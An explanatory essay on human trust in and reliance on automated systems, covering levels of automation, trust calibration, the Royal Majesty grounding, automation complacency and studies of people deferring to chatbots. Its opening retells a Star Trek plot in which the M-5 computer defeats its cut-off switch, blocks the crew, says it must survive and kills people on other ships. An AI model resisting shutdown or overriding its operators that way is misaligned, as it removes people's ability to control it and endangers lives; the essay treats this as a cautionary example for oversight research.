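# Human trust in automated systems and the handing of command to machines that outperform their commanders

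## What does it mean to hand command to a machine?

Machines have steered ships, flown aircraft and run industrial plants for decades, and psychologists and engineers have long studied how the people in charge come to depend on them. An operator works with or supervises an automated system. A commander, such as a ship's master or an aircraft's pilot in command, has authority over a vessel, unit or operation and answers for what it does. For most of the history of automation, the commander had better judgement than the equipment. The case is harder when the equipment makes better decisions but a human still holds the authority. "The Ultimate Computer", an episode of the American television series *Star Trek* broadcast on 8 March 1968, dramatised this case, and its plot illustrates most of the distinctions needed to discuss the subject.

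### The M-5 takes over a starship

The starship Enterprise receives orders to test the M-5, a computer built to run all the ship's systems. Its captain, James Kirk, keeps a crew of only twenty. Commodore Robert Wesley, who brings the orders, tells him to "sit back and let the machine do the work" (Atkinson and Myers, *Star Trek Re-Watch*, 2010). According to TV Tropes, the computer's designer, Richard Daystrom, fits a cut-off switch to Kirk's chair so that the captain can return the ship to manual control.

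The early tests go well. The M-5 puts the ship into orbit around a planet and proposes a landing party. Reactor's *The Ultimate Computer* recounts that the M-5 leaves out Kirk and the ship's doctor as non-essential and picks a junior geologist over Kirk's choice because the man once served on a merchant vessel in the area. Two friendly ships then stage a surprise drill, with their weapons at minimal power according to the *Episode Review of Star Trek*. The M-5 answers the hail, sounds the alert and fights before the crew can touch a control. The helmsman and the navigator can only read out what the ship is doing. The M-5 wins, and Wesley sends his regards to Kirk as "Captain Dunsel", using cadet slang for a part with no useful purpose.

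Then the M-5 diverts the Enterprise towards the Woden, an unmanned ore freighter that is not part of any test, and destroys it. Kirk uses the switch and nothing happens. A force field keeps the crew away from the computer, and a crewman named Harper dies when he tries to cut its power. Two officers rewire the steering by hand, but the M-5 has already moved its controls to other circuits. When four friendly ships arrive for the planned exercise, the M-5 attacks them at full power, killing 53 people on one and everyone aboard another. Wesley, who cannot reach Kirk because the M-5 has blocked communications, assumes that Kirk ordered the attack and asks permission to destroy the Enterprise. Kirk ends the fight by persuading the M-5 that it has committed murder, which its own principles forbid, and it shuts itself down.

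### Task, decision, command

A commander can give a machine three different things. Kirk means to give the M-5 only two of them, but it ends up with all three.

A task is work with a known goal and a known way to tell whether it has been done right. Holding an orbit is a task, and so is keeping a ship on a compass heading, which autopilots do better than a tired helmsman. A decision is a choice among options when reasonable people might choose differently. Picking the landing party is a decision because Kirk and the M-5 can consider the same planet and crew and choose different people, as they do. Giving a machine a decision means accepting its choice without working through the problem oneself.

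Command is a level above both. It consists of choosing the aims, setting the limits within which others may act, and answering for the result. On a merchant ship, the master decides that the ship will make port by Thursday and writes standing orders telling the officers who keep watch at night to call if another vessel will pass within one mile or if visibility drops below three miles. Within those limits, the officer of the watch makes dozens of decisions without asking. The officer does not take command by making them, and neither does an autopilot or a collision-avoidance program that works within the same orders. If the ship hits something, the master will have to explain why the orders didn't set a wider limit, such as two miles.

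Limits can also be wide or narrow in several ways at once. A manager who lets a subordinate spend $5,000 without asking has handed over more authority than one who wants to approve anything above $100, even if both subordinates do the same job. Similarly, a machine that may alter course by ninety degrees has more authority than one that may alter it by five.

In the episode, nobody decides to give the M-5 command. Wesley's superiors choose the aim of the mission, and Kirk insists on taking back control between the early tests. But once the switch fails, the M-5 picks its own aim (it says that it must survive) and its own limits (full power, live torpedoes). Kirk is still answerable for what the ship does, and Wesley's ships are about to kill him for it. A machine may therefore come to set the aim and limits of command while a person is left to answer for the results. Gaube, Langer and colleagues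 (2026) warn of the same split outside fiction in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight of AI systems. They argue that badly designed oversight produces an illusion of control, because it gives people the responsibility to prevent harm without the means.

### How much the machine does

Engineers needed a finer scale than "manual" and "automatic" well before anyone could build an M-5. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied remotely operated underwater vehicles with cameras and mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and fully independent robots did not exist, so the practical course was to add some computer control to a machine that a person still directed. The report's ten-level scale describes how the person and the computer divide the work. The original table ran to three pages, and most later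 work uses a condensed form, roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human decides and acts |
| 2 | Lays out the full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
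| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, without regard to the human |

The important step is from level 5, where the machine acts only if the human approves, to level 6, where it acts unless the human objects. At level 6, an officer who has left the bridge to make coffee has in effect given the machine permission to go ahead.

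According to the later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the scale in the 1978 report was meant to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and was never intended as a design guide. People used it as one anyway, and Sheridan remarked in 2000 that others had taken the levels more seriously than he expected. Critics object most to the scale's single dimension, which implies that every increase in automation must reduce human control.

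*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) deals with part of that objection. It separates four kinds of work that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Each can be automated to a different level. On a modern ship's bridge, the radar finds and tracks other ships with almost no human help, and a computer works out how close each will pass. An officer then chooses the manoeuvre, and the autopilot moves the rudder. The question "how automated is this ship?" therefore has four answers. The model also helps to place decision-support systems, which can be highly automated in gathering and analysing information, and can recommend an action, while formally leaving the choice entirely to a person.

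A simpler vocabulary, common in military and legal writing, asks only where the human stands.

With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves. At level 5, for example, a collision-avoidance program proposes a turn of 20 degrees to starboard, and the rudder stays still until the officer of the watch presses "accept".

With a human on the loop, as at levels 6 and 7, the machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in. The autopilot follows a planned route, turning at each waypoint, while the officer watches the chart display and can take the wheel.

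When a human is out of the loop, no one approves or supervises what the machine does. A ship operates at level 10 if it crosses open water at night with an empty bridge and no one watching from shore, while its software steers it around traffic. Levels 8 and 9 are harder to classify, because a supervisor who must ask for information, and does not know there is anything to ask about, supervises in name only.

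These labels apply to particular actions rather than to a ship as a whole. An officer on an ordinary vessel is on the loop for the course and out of the loop for the hundreds of small rudder corrections that hold it. The label also depends on how much time the human has to intervene. If a system allows ten seconds for a veto but the officer needs thirty to identify the other vessel, the officer is out of the loop in practice, even if the manual describes the role as on the loop. This happened in the M-5's first drill. The cut-off switch presumably still worked, but the fight moved faster than a person could judge it.

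Being on the loop is an odd job. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of posts that give operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Wesley's joke about Captain Dunsel is about Kirk having little to do, but Kirk is nearly killed because he still has the responsibility.

### Trust, reliance and the power to stop

Kirk does not trust the M-5, but he lets it run his ship for much of the episode. Researchers distinguish trusting a machine from letting it take control, though everyday speech would blur the two.

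Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as an attitude, the belief that an agent, human or machine, will help one reach one's goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Culley and Madhavan (2013), in *Trust in automation and automation designers*, adopt that wording, as does much of the research since. Trust is needed only when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. Reliance is behaviour. It means letting the system decide or act, whatever one thinks of it. Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for its user to understand completely, as is normal for anyone who works with a modern navigation computer. But trust does not determine reliance, and people may rely on a system they distrust or decline to rely on one they trust.

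A person can rely on a machine without trusting it. Suppose a shipping company cuts the night watch to one officer, who distrusts the autopilot because she has seen it wander off course in a following sea. She leaves it on because she must also keep the lookout and answer the radio. Kirk also distrusts the M-5 but uses it because he has orders to. An observer who counted only how often each of them switched the machine off would wrongly conclude that they trusted it.

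Someone can also trust a machine without relying on it. A ship's master who thinks the autopilot steers better than he does may still steer for an hour each day to stay in practice, or take the wheel where port rules require a person to steer. Spock, the Enterprise's science officer, admires the M-5's performance but has no wish to serve under it.

Another much-cited definition, from organisational research of the 1990s, treats trust as an intention, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another's actions. That definition makes the reluctant night officer hard to describe, because she is in a sense willing but expects trouble. Trust here means an attitude, which keeps her case clear.

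Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how reliable the system is. Suppose a program predicts how close other vessels will pass and is right 95 times in 100. An officer's trust is well calibrated if the officer expects it to be right 95 times, too high if the officer expects 100, and too low if the officer expects 70. But a single figure can mislead when reliability varies with conditions. If the program is right 99 times in 100 on the open sea and 60 times in 100 among fishing boats near a harbour, an officer who expects 95 everywhere trusts it slightly too little on the open sea and dangerously too much near the harbour.

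Poor calibration leads to two kinds of failure that Lee and See call misuse (relying on automation where its assumptions do not hold) and disuse (rejecting automation that would have helped). They add that reliance is usually a matter of degree, though researchers often treat it as all or nothing. An officer who accepts the machine's course but checks it against the radar every few minutes relies on it less than one who accepts it and turns to paperwork.

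An override is a human decision that replaces or stops the machine's, and it takes more than permission. Gaube and colleagues point out that an overseer must understand the situation well enough to see that something needs doing, and must have enough causal influence to do it. Kirk has the authority and the understanding but no working switch. A passenger who has a working emergency stop button but no idea what the vehicle is about to hit is no safer, because they don't know when to press it.

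### What "performs better" means

All of this matters more because the claim that "the machine performs better" usually leaves several terms of the comparison unspecified, so one can't simply look up whether it is true.

Suppose a captain and a machine each make 1,000 approaches to the same harbour. The figure is invented, but this kind of problem is not unusual.

| | Captain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
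| Scrapes, at €50,000 each | 20 | 4 |
| Groundings, at €10 million each | 0 | 1 |
| Total errors | 20 | 5 |
| Total harm | €1 million | €10.2 million |

The machine makes a quarter as many errors as the captain but does about ten times as much damage on average. An error rate counts every mistake equally. Expected harm is the probability of each kind of mistake times the damage it does, added up over all kinds. On each approach, the captain has a 2% chance of a mistake that does €50,000 of damage, so the expected harm is €1,000. The machine has a 0.4% chance of a €50,000 mistake and a 0.1% chance of a €10 million one, so its expected harm is €10,200.

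The comparison depends almost entirely on how often the machine runs aground. It would match the captain if it did so once in 12,500 approaches instead of once in 1,000. At once in 20,000, its expected harm would fall to €700 per approach and it would be better on average, but its worst case would still be a €10 million loss that this captain never causes. Whether that is acceptable depends on who bears the loss. A company with two hundred ships can afford an occasional grounding and keep the savings, but a family with one ship might be ruined. However, if all two hundred of the company's ships run the same program, one fault may put several of them aground in the same week, whereas captains are less likely to have bad days at the same time.

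The example could easily be unfair to machines, because real captains run ships aground too. If this one did so once in 1,000 approaches, as well as scraping them, his expected harm would be €11,000, more than the machine's. Neither error count, 20 or 5, shows which of the two should be in charge.

Tests also tend to miss rare events. A machine that runs aground once in 1,000 approaches on average has about a 37 per cent chance of completing a trial of 1,000 approaches without running aground (0.999 to the power of 1,000). If it did, it would look five times better than the captain, with €200,000 of damage against €1 million. Testers would need about 37,500 approaches without a grounding to be 95 per cent sure that the true rate is below the break-even point of one in 12,500.

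That calculation also assumes that the test resembles the job. The M-5 had passed tests involving course changes, an orbit, a personnel choice and a mock battle, but it failed when it met the Woden, which was neither an opponent nor part of a drill. It failed again in a later exercise that was closer to something it had already done because, as Atkinson and Myers observe, it did not recognise the approaching ships as players in a game. The earlier drill had scored manoeuvres and hits but had not tested whether the computer could tell an exercise from a war, probably because no human captain would need such a test. Test results can also become outdated. Gaube and colleagues list a gradual loss of performance after the system goes into use among the risks of AI systems, so a machine that once outperformed the captain may not continue to do so.

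The basis of comparison also matters, because a machine may outperform a captain who works alone and still do worse than a captain who has its advice. Gaube and colleagues call it synergy when the pair does better than either would separately. They rank synergy as the most demanding form of oversight, because the human must correct the machine's errors and leave its good decisions alone.

Whether a machine outperforms its commander depends on whose measure is used. Wesley's drill counts hits. Daystrom counts the lives that would no longer be at risk in space, and when Kirk asks about Harper he replies that "the crewman merely got in the way", a line recorded by TrekCore. Spock concludes at the end that computers are "more efficient than human beings, not better". The same disagreement arises on real ships. A routing program that saves 4 per cent of fuel by taking a ship through rougher water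 performs better for the owner who pays for the fuel. The crew, who are seasick and working on a wet deck, might rate it differently, and so might the authorities whose coast the ship could be wrecked on. The program cannot determine which of them is right. Whoever chose fuel as the thing to minimise was exercising command, whether or not they thought of it that way.

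## Why do people come to rely on a machine that outperforms them?

People seem to decide whether to rely on a machine by weighing their trust in it against their confidence in themselves. This fairly simple account fits most of the evidence from decades of psychological research, first in simulated factories and more recently with algorithms and chatbots. For example, an officer deciding when to let a navigation computer steer must judge from a few months' experience with it, what colleagues and the manufacturer have told her, and her opinion of her own ability, because she never sees a comparison of her results with the machine's over many approaches.

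### What trust in a machine rests on

Lee and See identify three grounds for trust in a machine. Performance is what the machine does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present job falls within what they intended. An officer who trusts a collision-avoidance program because it has been right about forty crossings is relying on performance. If she trusts it because she knows how it combines radar with the positions that other ships transmit, she is relying on process. On her first night with it, she may have only purpose to rely on, which she learns from a manual that describes what the program is for.

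People also infer one basis of trust from another. They take a long run of good results as a sign of a sound method, and a sound method as a sign that the machine will do well in untested cases. Trust tends to be stable when it has several bases and can collapse quickly when it has only one. After the M-5 won its surprise drill, Wesley had excellent evidence that it performed well but almost none about how it worked.

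An early theory held that trust in a machine grows as trust between people does, from predictability through dependability to faith. Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray found nearly the reverse in 1996, when operators who had read a description of an automatic controller's purpose began with faith in it. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the experiment with undergraduates and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. This failed replication lends some support to Lee and See's earlier proposal that trust develops in no fixed order and that people build it from whatever information they have.

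Trust that is well calibrated on average can still be wrong in a particular situation, because a program may be far less reliable near a harbour than on the open sea. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely trust follows differences in capability, and "specificity" for whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment. People can make some of these distinctions. In two sets of experiments, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of the faulty one.

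### How a fault changes trust

Much of the evidence comes from a simulated pasteurisation plant that John Lee and Neville Moray used in the early 1990s. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes their 1992 study, in which participants ran two pumps and a heater, each of which they could work by hand or leave to an automatic controller. Over three days, they did ten practice runs and then 50 trials for the experiment itself, and a pump malfunctioned on trials 26 and 40.

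Trust fell after a fault and took time to recover. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation describes the change. In its simplest form, such an equation reads

dT/dt = (T* − T) / τ

where T is the operator's present trust, T* is the level that the machine's current behaviour would eventually produce, and τ (the time constant) sets how slowly trust moves towards it. Suppose that an officer's trust stands at 90 out of 100 when a fault develops that warrants only 50. If her trust closes 30 per cent of the remaining gap on each trip, it falls to 78, then 70, then 64. Three trips after the machine changed, she still trusts it too much. If a technician then repairs it, the same lag will leave her trusting it too little.

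Real operators depart from this curve in several ways. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reviews research which found that failures change trust more than successes do. A small fault with erratic effects damaged trust more than a large constant error, presumably because operators can correct for an error that is always the same. Early experience also has a lasting effect. When a system started out unreliable and improved, people continued to trust it less, but they were more forgiving of one that started well and got worse.

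A machine that outperforms its operator and seldom fails makes a good first impression, and the long stretches between failures give lost trust time to recover. If it fails once a year, the operator's trust may recover completely before the next failure.

### Trust in the machine, confidence in oneself

Trust alone was a poor guide to who would switch the automation on. John Lee, the Lee of Lee and See, worked out why in his doctoral research. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments with the pasteurisation plant in which operators rated both their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in running the plant by hand. People with high trust and low self-confidence tended to use the automation, and people with the opposite ratings tended to work manually. One can write the tendency as

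D = T − S + b

where T is trust, S is self-confidence and b is a personal leaning for or against automation. The larger D is, the more the operator hands over. Lee's actual model also followed how the ratings changed over time. With individual leanings included, it accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in operators' use of the three controllers. That is a remarkably good fit for human behaviour, though some of it belongs to the leanings, which a later experiment linked to operators' general attitudes towards automation.

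The formula suggests that being outperformed has such a strong effect because it raises trust in the machine and lowers self-confidence at the same time. Suppose that an officer with no particular leaning rates her trust in the docking computer at 70 and her confidence in herself at 80, so she docks by hand. Over one season she watches the computer bring the ship in more smoothly than she does, and her trust rises to 85 while her self-confidence falls to 65. Her trust has risen by 15 points, but D has risen by 30, from −10 to +20. This is an inference from the model, but it is consistent with a study of a car navigation aid that Lee and See cite, in which errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, where they felt confident, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

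Both ratings are impressions and can be wrong. In another experiment in the same review, people were more confident in themselves than in an automated system that imitated their behaviour and performed exactly as well. In a comparison of students with airline pilots, the students were more self-confident, tended to distrust automation, and handed less over to it. The pilots' greater familiarity with automation seems to have mattered more than any difference in skill.

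An operator's choice to use a machine or not tends to reinforce itself. Lee and See describe a loop in which people rely on a machine, see it work, trust it more and rely on it more. Someone who switches it off learns nothing further about it. This applies particularly to machines that carry out actions. An officer can glance at a radar's warnings while she steers for herself, but she can't observe how an autopilot would have steered unless she turns it on. Two officers who begin with almost the same opinion of a new autopilot may therefore end up with one always using it and the other never using it. Lee also found that operators monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it, so they may miss faults in a machine they have come to trust.

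Later work mostly supports the idea that people weigh their trust in automation against their confidence in themselves. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reviewed the literature and concluded that trust and use are only loosely correlated. In her own experiment on warehouse management, people used automation more when their trust was high and their self-confidence low. Making the task harder had no effect on use, but it had not lowered their self-confidence either. In a second experiment, in which participants looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, use differed between the easiest and hardest levels. In a third, how hard people felt they were working also influenced whether they used the automation, so even a confident captain may hand over control when he is busy.

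The main dissent comes from *Effects of trust, self-confidence, and feedback on the use of decision automation* (2019), which found no support for the idea that misuse and disuse result from people comparing their confidence in themselves with their trust in the machine. It suggests that people may divide the work as they would with a teammate, without settling who is responsible for what. Both accounts could be true, since the comparison predicts roughly how much an operator will use a machine, while unclear responsibilities might explain why she uses it at the wrong moments.

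### Aversion and appreciation

Two findings about how people respond to algorithms appear to conflict. *Algorithm aversion* (Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, 2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it afterwards, even when they had also seen it forecast better than a human. *Algorithm appreciation* (Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, 2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

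The studies tested people at different stages, since Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm err, while Logg's generally knew only its reputation. Lee and See cite research in which people who expected automation to be perfect stopped using it when it wasn't. The same person can easily trust a machine highly at first and then react sharply to its first error. Lee and See also report that people say they prefer automated aids to human ones but are more likely to reject the automated aid in practice. A study may therefore find appreciation if it asks for people's opinions but aversion if it records their choices.

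Reliance also depends on the alternative to the algorithm. In Logg's experiments, the preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate instead of another person's, and experienced forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did. Both results are expected if people weigh their trust in the machine against their confidence in themselves, because people find it harder to set aside their own judgement than a stranger's, and experts find it harder still.

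Experience with AI may also affect how much people rely on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave members of the public in several countries an identification task in a national-security setting, with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which is following a system's wrong advice or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A plausible explanation is that people with a little knowledge have learned that these systems are impressive but not where they fail. But people did not acquire their experience at random, so those who study AI may differ from others in many other ways, and no one in the experiment was responsible for a real aircraft.

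### Cognitive surrender

Chatbots make handing over a decision easier than any autopilot did, because they answer almost any question and give reasons. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested what people do when such an answer is wrong. They call it "cognitive surrender" when a person adopts an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish this from offloading, in which a person delegates part of a problem but keeps thinking about it.

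The three experiments used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 participants worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, in random order, with a short explanation either way. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but its age matters little because the experimenters decided when it would be wrong.

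People who worked alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to give right answers and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones. They opened it on a little over half of the puzzles, but when they opened it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8 per cent of the time. Access also raised their average confidence in their answers from 65.3 to 77.0 per cent, and that confidence did not fall significantly among those who had received more wrong answers.

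This last result complicates the account of self-confidence. Lee's operators rated their ability to run a plant by hand, while Shaw and Nave's participants rated answers that were partly the chatbot's. A person who uses a chatbot's good answers may feel more capable even as she contributes less. She would then not lose confidence as other outperformed operators do, and so would miss a sign that something has changed.

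The figure of 79.8 per cent needs careful reading, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Some participants who "followed" it would have made the same mistake alone. The experiment also did not observe participants' thinking, so it counted someone who read the explanation, checked it badly and agreed as having surrendered, just like someone who copied the answer at once. The drop of 14.3 points below the unaided group is better evidence of harm, because the experiment assigned the chatbot at random.

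The second and third experiments tested whether circumstances change the pattern. Every participant could use the chatbot on all puzzles except one, which was placed at random and served as the baseline. The second experiment gave some people 30 seconds per puzzle. The third paid some people 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Its last two columns cover only people who consulted the chatbot on at least two puzzles.

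| Condition | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| 30-second limit | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
| No reward or feedback | 42.4 | 77.2 | 26.8 |
| Reward and feedback | 64.2 | 84.8 | 40.6 |

Everyone did worse under time pressure, and the gap between the last two columns stayed at about 60 points. It is less clear whether hurried people surrender more. In the second experiment they followed wrong advice about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3 against 74.6 per cent), and Shaw and Nave found no reliable sign that the time limit changed how well people told good advice from bad. They nevertheless conclude from a pooled analysis of all three experiments that time pressure increased surrender.

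The results differ because the analyses count different things. The pooled analysis compares people who followed a wrong answer with people who rejected it and found the right one. Among cases in which people had consulted a chatbot that was wrong, successful corrections fell to 6.2 per cent under time pressure, while failed corrections rose to 13.8 per cent. Much of the apparent surrender therefore comes from people who resisted the chatbot but had no time to solve the puzzle themselves. The estimate that the odds of surrendering were about three times higher under pressure is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88.

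Rewards and feedback reduced surrender, raising the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent. But people still accepted wrong advice more often than not, and those who used the chatbot regularly did far worse with a wrong chatbot (40.6 per cent) than participants did on the puzzle without one (64.2 per cent). The design does not show whether the money or the feedback caused the improvement, because the same people received both.

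In the first experiment, participants who reported more trust in AI consulted the chatbot more and followed its wrong answers more often, while those who scored higher on a short reasoning test were better at resisting them. These results come from one short session with puzzles, so they don't show what people do after months with the same system.

### What experienced users do

Coding agents, which are AI programs that write software, run commands and edit files by themselves, offer some evidence about longer use. Their users can either approve each action (human in the loop) or let the agent proceed without asking (human on the loop). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users of the company's agent, Claude Code, let it approve its own actions in a larger share of their sessions than new users did. They also interrupted it more often while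 it worked.

Together, the two habits suggest that people stop checking every step and start watching for the moments when the agent goes wrong, much as a ship's master stops approving a trusted officer's every course change but still comes to the bridge in fog. The first habit alone would look like growing complacency. There are other possible explanations for the pattern. People who had bad experiences with the agent may have stopped using it, leaving a more trusting group, and experienced users may set harder tasks that need more interruptions. The agent may also have been right when it was interrupted, so an interruption shows only that the user was paying attention.

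### Reasonable reliance and over-reliance

Following a machine that turns out to be wrong is not always a mistake. Lee and See accept that relying on imperfect automation can be appropriate even though it will sometimes lead to a bad outcome, and Shaw and Nave grant that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best policy. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people who had it averaged about 51 per cent accuracy overall, compared with 45.8 per cent for those who worked alone. They gained more from its correct answers than they lost from its errors.

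Whether reliance is reasonable depends on what the operator could have known and what it would have cost to find out. Suppose a ship's officer uses a program that is right 99 times in 100 on the open sea and 60 times in 100 near the harbour. An error costs €10,000 on average, and a radar check takes €200 worth of her time and catches four errors in five. On the open sea, a check saves €80 on average (0.01 × 0.8 × €10,000), less than it costs, so she is right to skip it, even though she will eventually miss an error it would have caught. Near the harbour, a check saves €3,200 on average, so skipping it is over-reliance even when nothing goes wrong. If an open-sea error could sink the ship and cost €10 million, she should check there too.

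Counting how often people follow a machine can't separate these cases. A better measure is how much more often they reject its bad advice than its good advice. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people without rewards or feedback rejected 20.0 per cent of the wrong answers they received and 12.4 per cent of the right ones, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. People with rewards and feedback rejected more of the wrong answers (42.3 per cent) and fewer of the right ones (7.8 per cent).

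They had also learned within seconds whether each answer was right. An officer who accepts a recommended course and arrives safely doesn't find out whether her own course would have been better, or whether the program nearly ran the ship aground. Her trust may grow with every such voyage without her getting any better at recognising when to refuse a recommendation.

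## How well do people watch a machine that is almost always right?

People are generally bad at watching such a machine. They miss faults they would notice if they were doing the work themselves, and they explain away signs of trouble that don't match what the machine displays. In June 1995, four experienced officers on the cruise ship Royal Majesty went about 34 hours without noticing that the ship was drifting off course.

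### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June with 1,509 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). An autopilot steered the ship along a programmed route, using GPS positions to correct for wind and current. About 52 minutes out, the cable to the GPS receiver's antenna came loose. The receiver switched automatically to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. This estimate did not account for wind or current, so the autopilot no longer corrected for an east-north-easterly wind that pushed the ship sideways by about half a mile an hour on average.

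The receiver signaled the change by chirping for one second and then displaying "SOL" and "DR" in small letters for the rest of the voyage. But it was in the chart room, behind the main console, and the installer had not connected it to a louder alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid. The autopilot's designers, who worked for another company, expected a receiver without satellites to send blank data and had not programmed the autopilot to read the mark. The autopilot therefore treated the estimates as satellite positions.

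The officers had several ways to discover the error. Every hour they plotted the ship's position on a chart, as the master required, but they took the position from the same receiver the autopilot used, so the chart always agreed with the autopilot. The autopilot also had an alarm that would sound if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead reckoning. But the receiver was also on dead reckoning and used the same compass and speed instruments, so the alarm was comparing two nearly identical calculations. A depth alarm was still at its harbour setting of zero. At the usual three metres, it might have sounded 40 minutes before the grounding.

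The ship also carried a working Loran-C receiver, which finds a position from radio stations on land. The chief officer testified that he compared its position with the satellite receiver's at 5 pm and 6 pm on the second day and found the two about a mile apart. That is hard to believe, because the ship must by then have been well over ten miles off course. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two receivers.

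That evening the ship should have been entering the traffic lanes to Boston. The chief officer saw an object on the radar where he expected the buoy at the entrance. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck well to the west. He could not see it in the glare of the setting sun, but he told the master that the ship had passed the entrance buoy. The second officer, who took over at 8 pm, never found the next buoy. He had "checked the GPS and was on track", so when the master asked, he said he had seen it. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, which were on the island of Nantucket, and finally blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing. The master visited the bridge twice during this watch, looked at the chart and the electronic map, and left.

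At about 10.20 pm the ship veered sharply. The master ran to the bridge, switched on a second radar set to a longer range and saw Nantucket less than ten miles away. The ship struck a shoal at 10.25 pm, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the officers' over-reliance on the automated system. It also lists the company's failure to train them, defects in the system's design and operating procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. The officers trusted the system because it had worked well for three and a half years. When the satellite signal had failed before, the map had usually jumped about and the autopilot's alarm had sounded, so they took silence to mean the position was good. They had also stopped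 looking at the receiver's own status display, which left a backup alarm as their only check.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The manufacturer had foreseen part of this, warning in the autopilot's manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that never failed. The manufacturer proposed automating the supervision as the next stage of development. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had already explained why more automation does not remove the problem.

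Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considers factories and power plants whose designers regard the human operator as unreliable. These designers automate everything they can, which leaves the operator mostly to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, two tasks that people are poorly placed to do.

Laboratory studies found that even highly motivated people can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers may require the operator to keep a log, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The hourly plots on the Royal Majesty had the same weakness, and the numbers were also wrong.

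Supervision is even harder when the machine is better than its supervisor. The computer is used because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". An officer can reject a course that runs onto a charted rock, but if the computer proposes an odd-looking detour, she cannot easily tell whether the detour is a mistake or accounts for something she missed.

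Taking over from the machine suddenly is also hard, because the operator has had no time to prepare. Plant operators who worked by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in without warning can't do this, and may also be out of practice. The situation is also likely to be unusual, because the machine would have handled a usual one. Automatic control can even conceal a fault while it grows. If an autopilot applies a little more rudder each hour to offset a slow failure, the ship will stay straight and the officer won't learn that anything is wrong until the rudder can turn no further.

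Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which need operators to step in least often, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She argued from earlier studies and industrial examples rather than running an experiment. Later experiments supported much of her argument but suggested that her claim about vigilance needs qualifying.

### Experiments on missed faults and wrong advice

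Automation complacency means checking a system less than its failure rate and the stakes call for. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence of its effects. Forty people used a PC flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some people and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for the rest. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability were much worse than the others at catching the system's failures.

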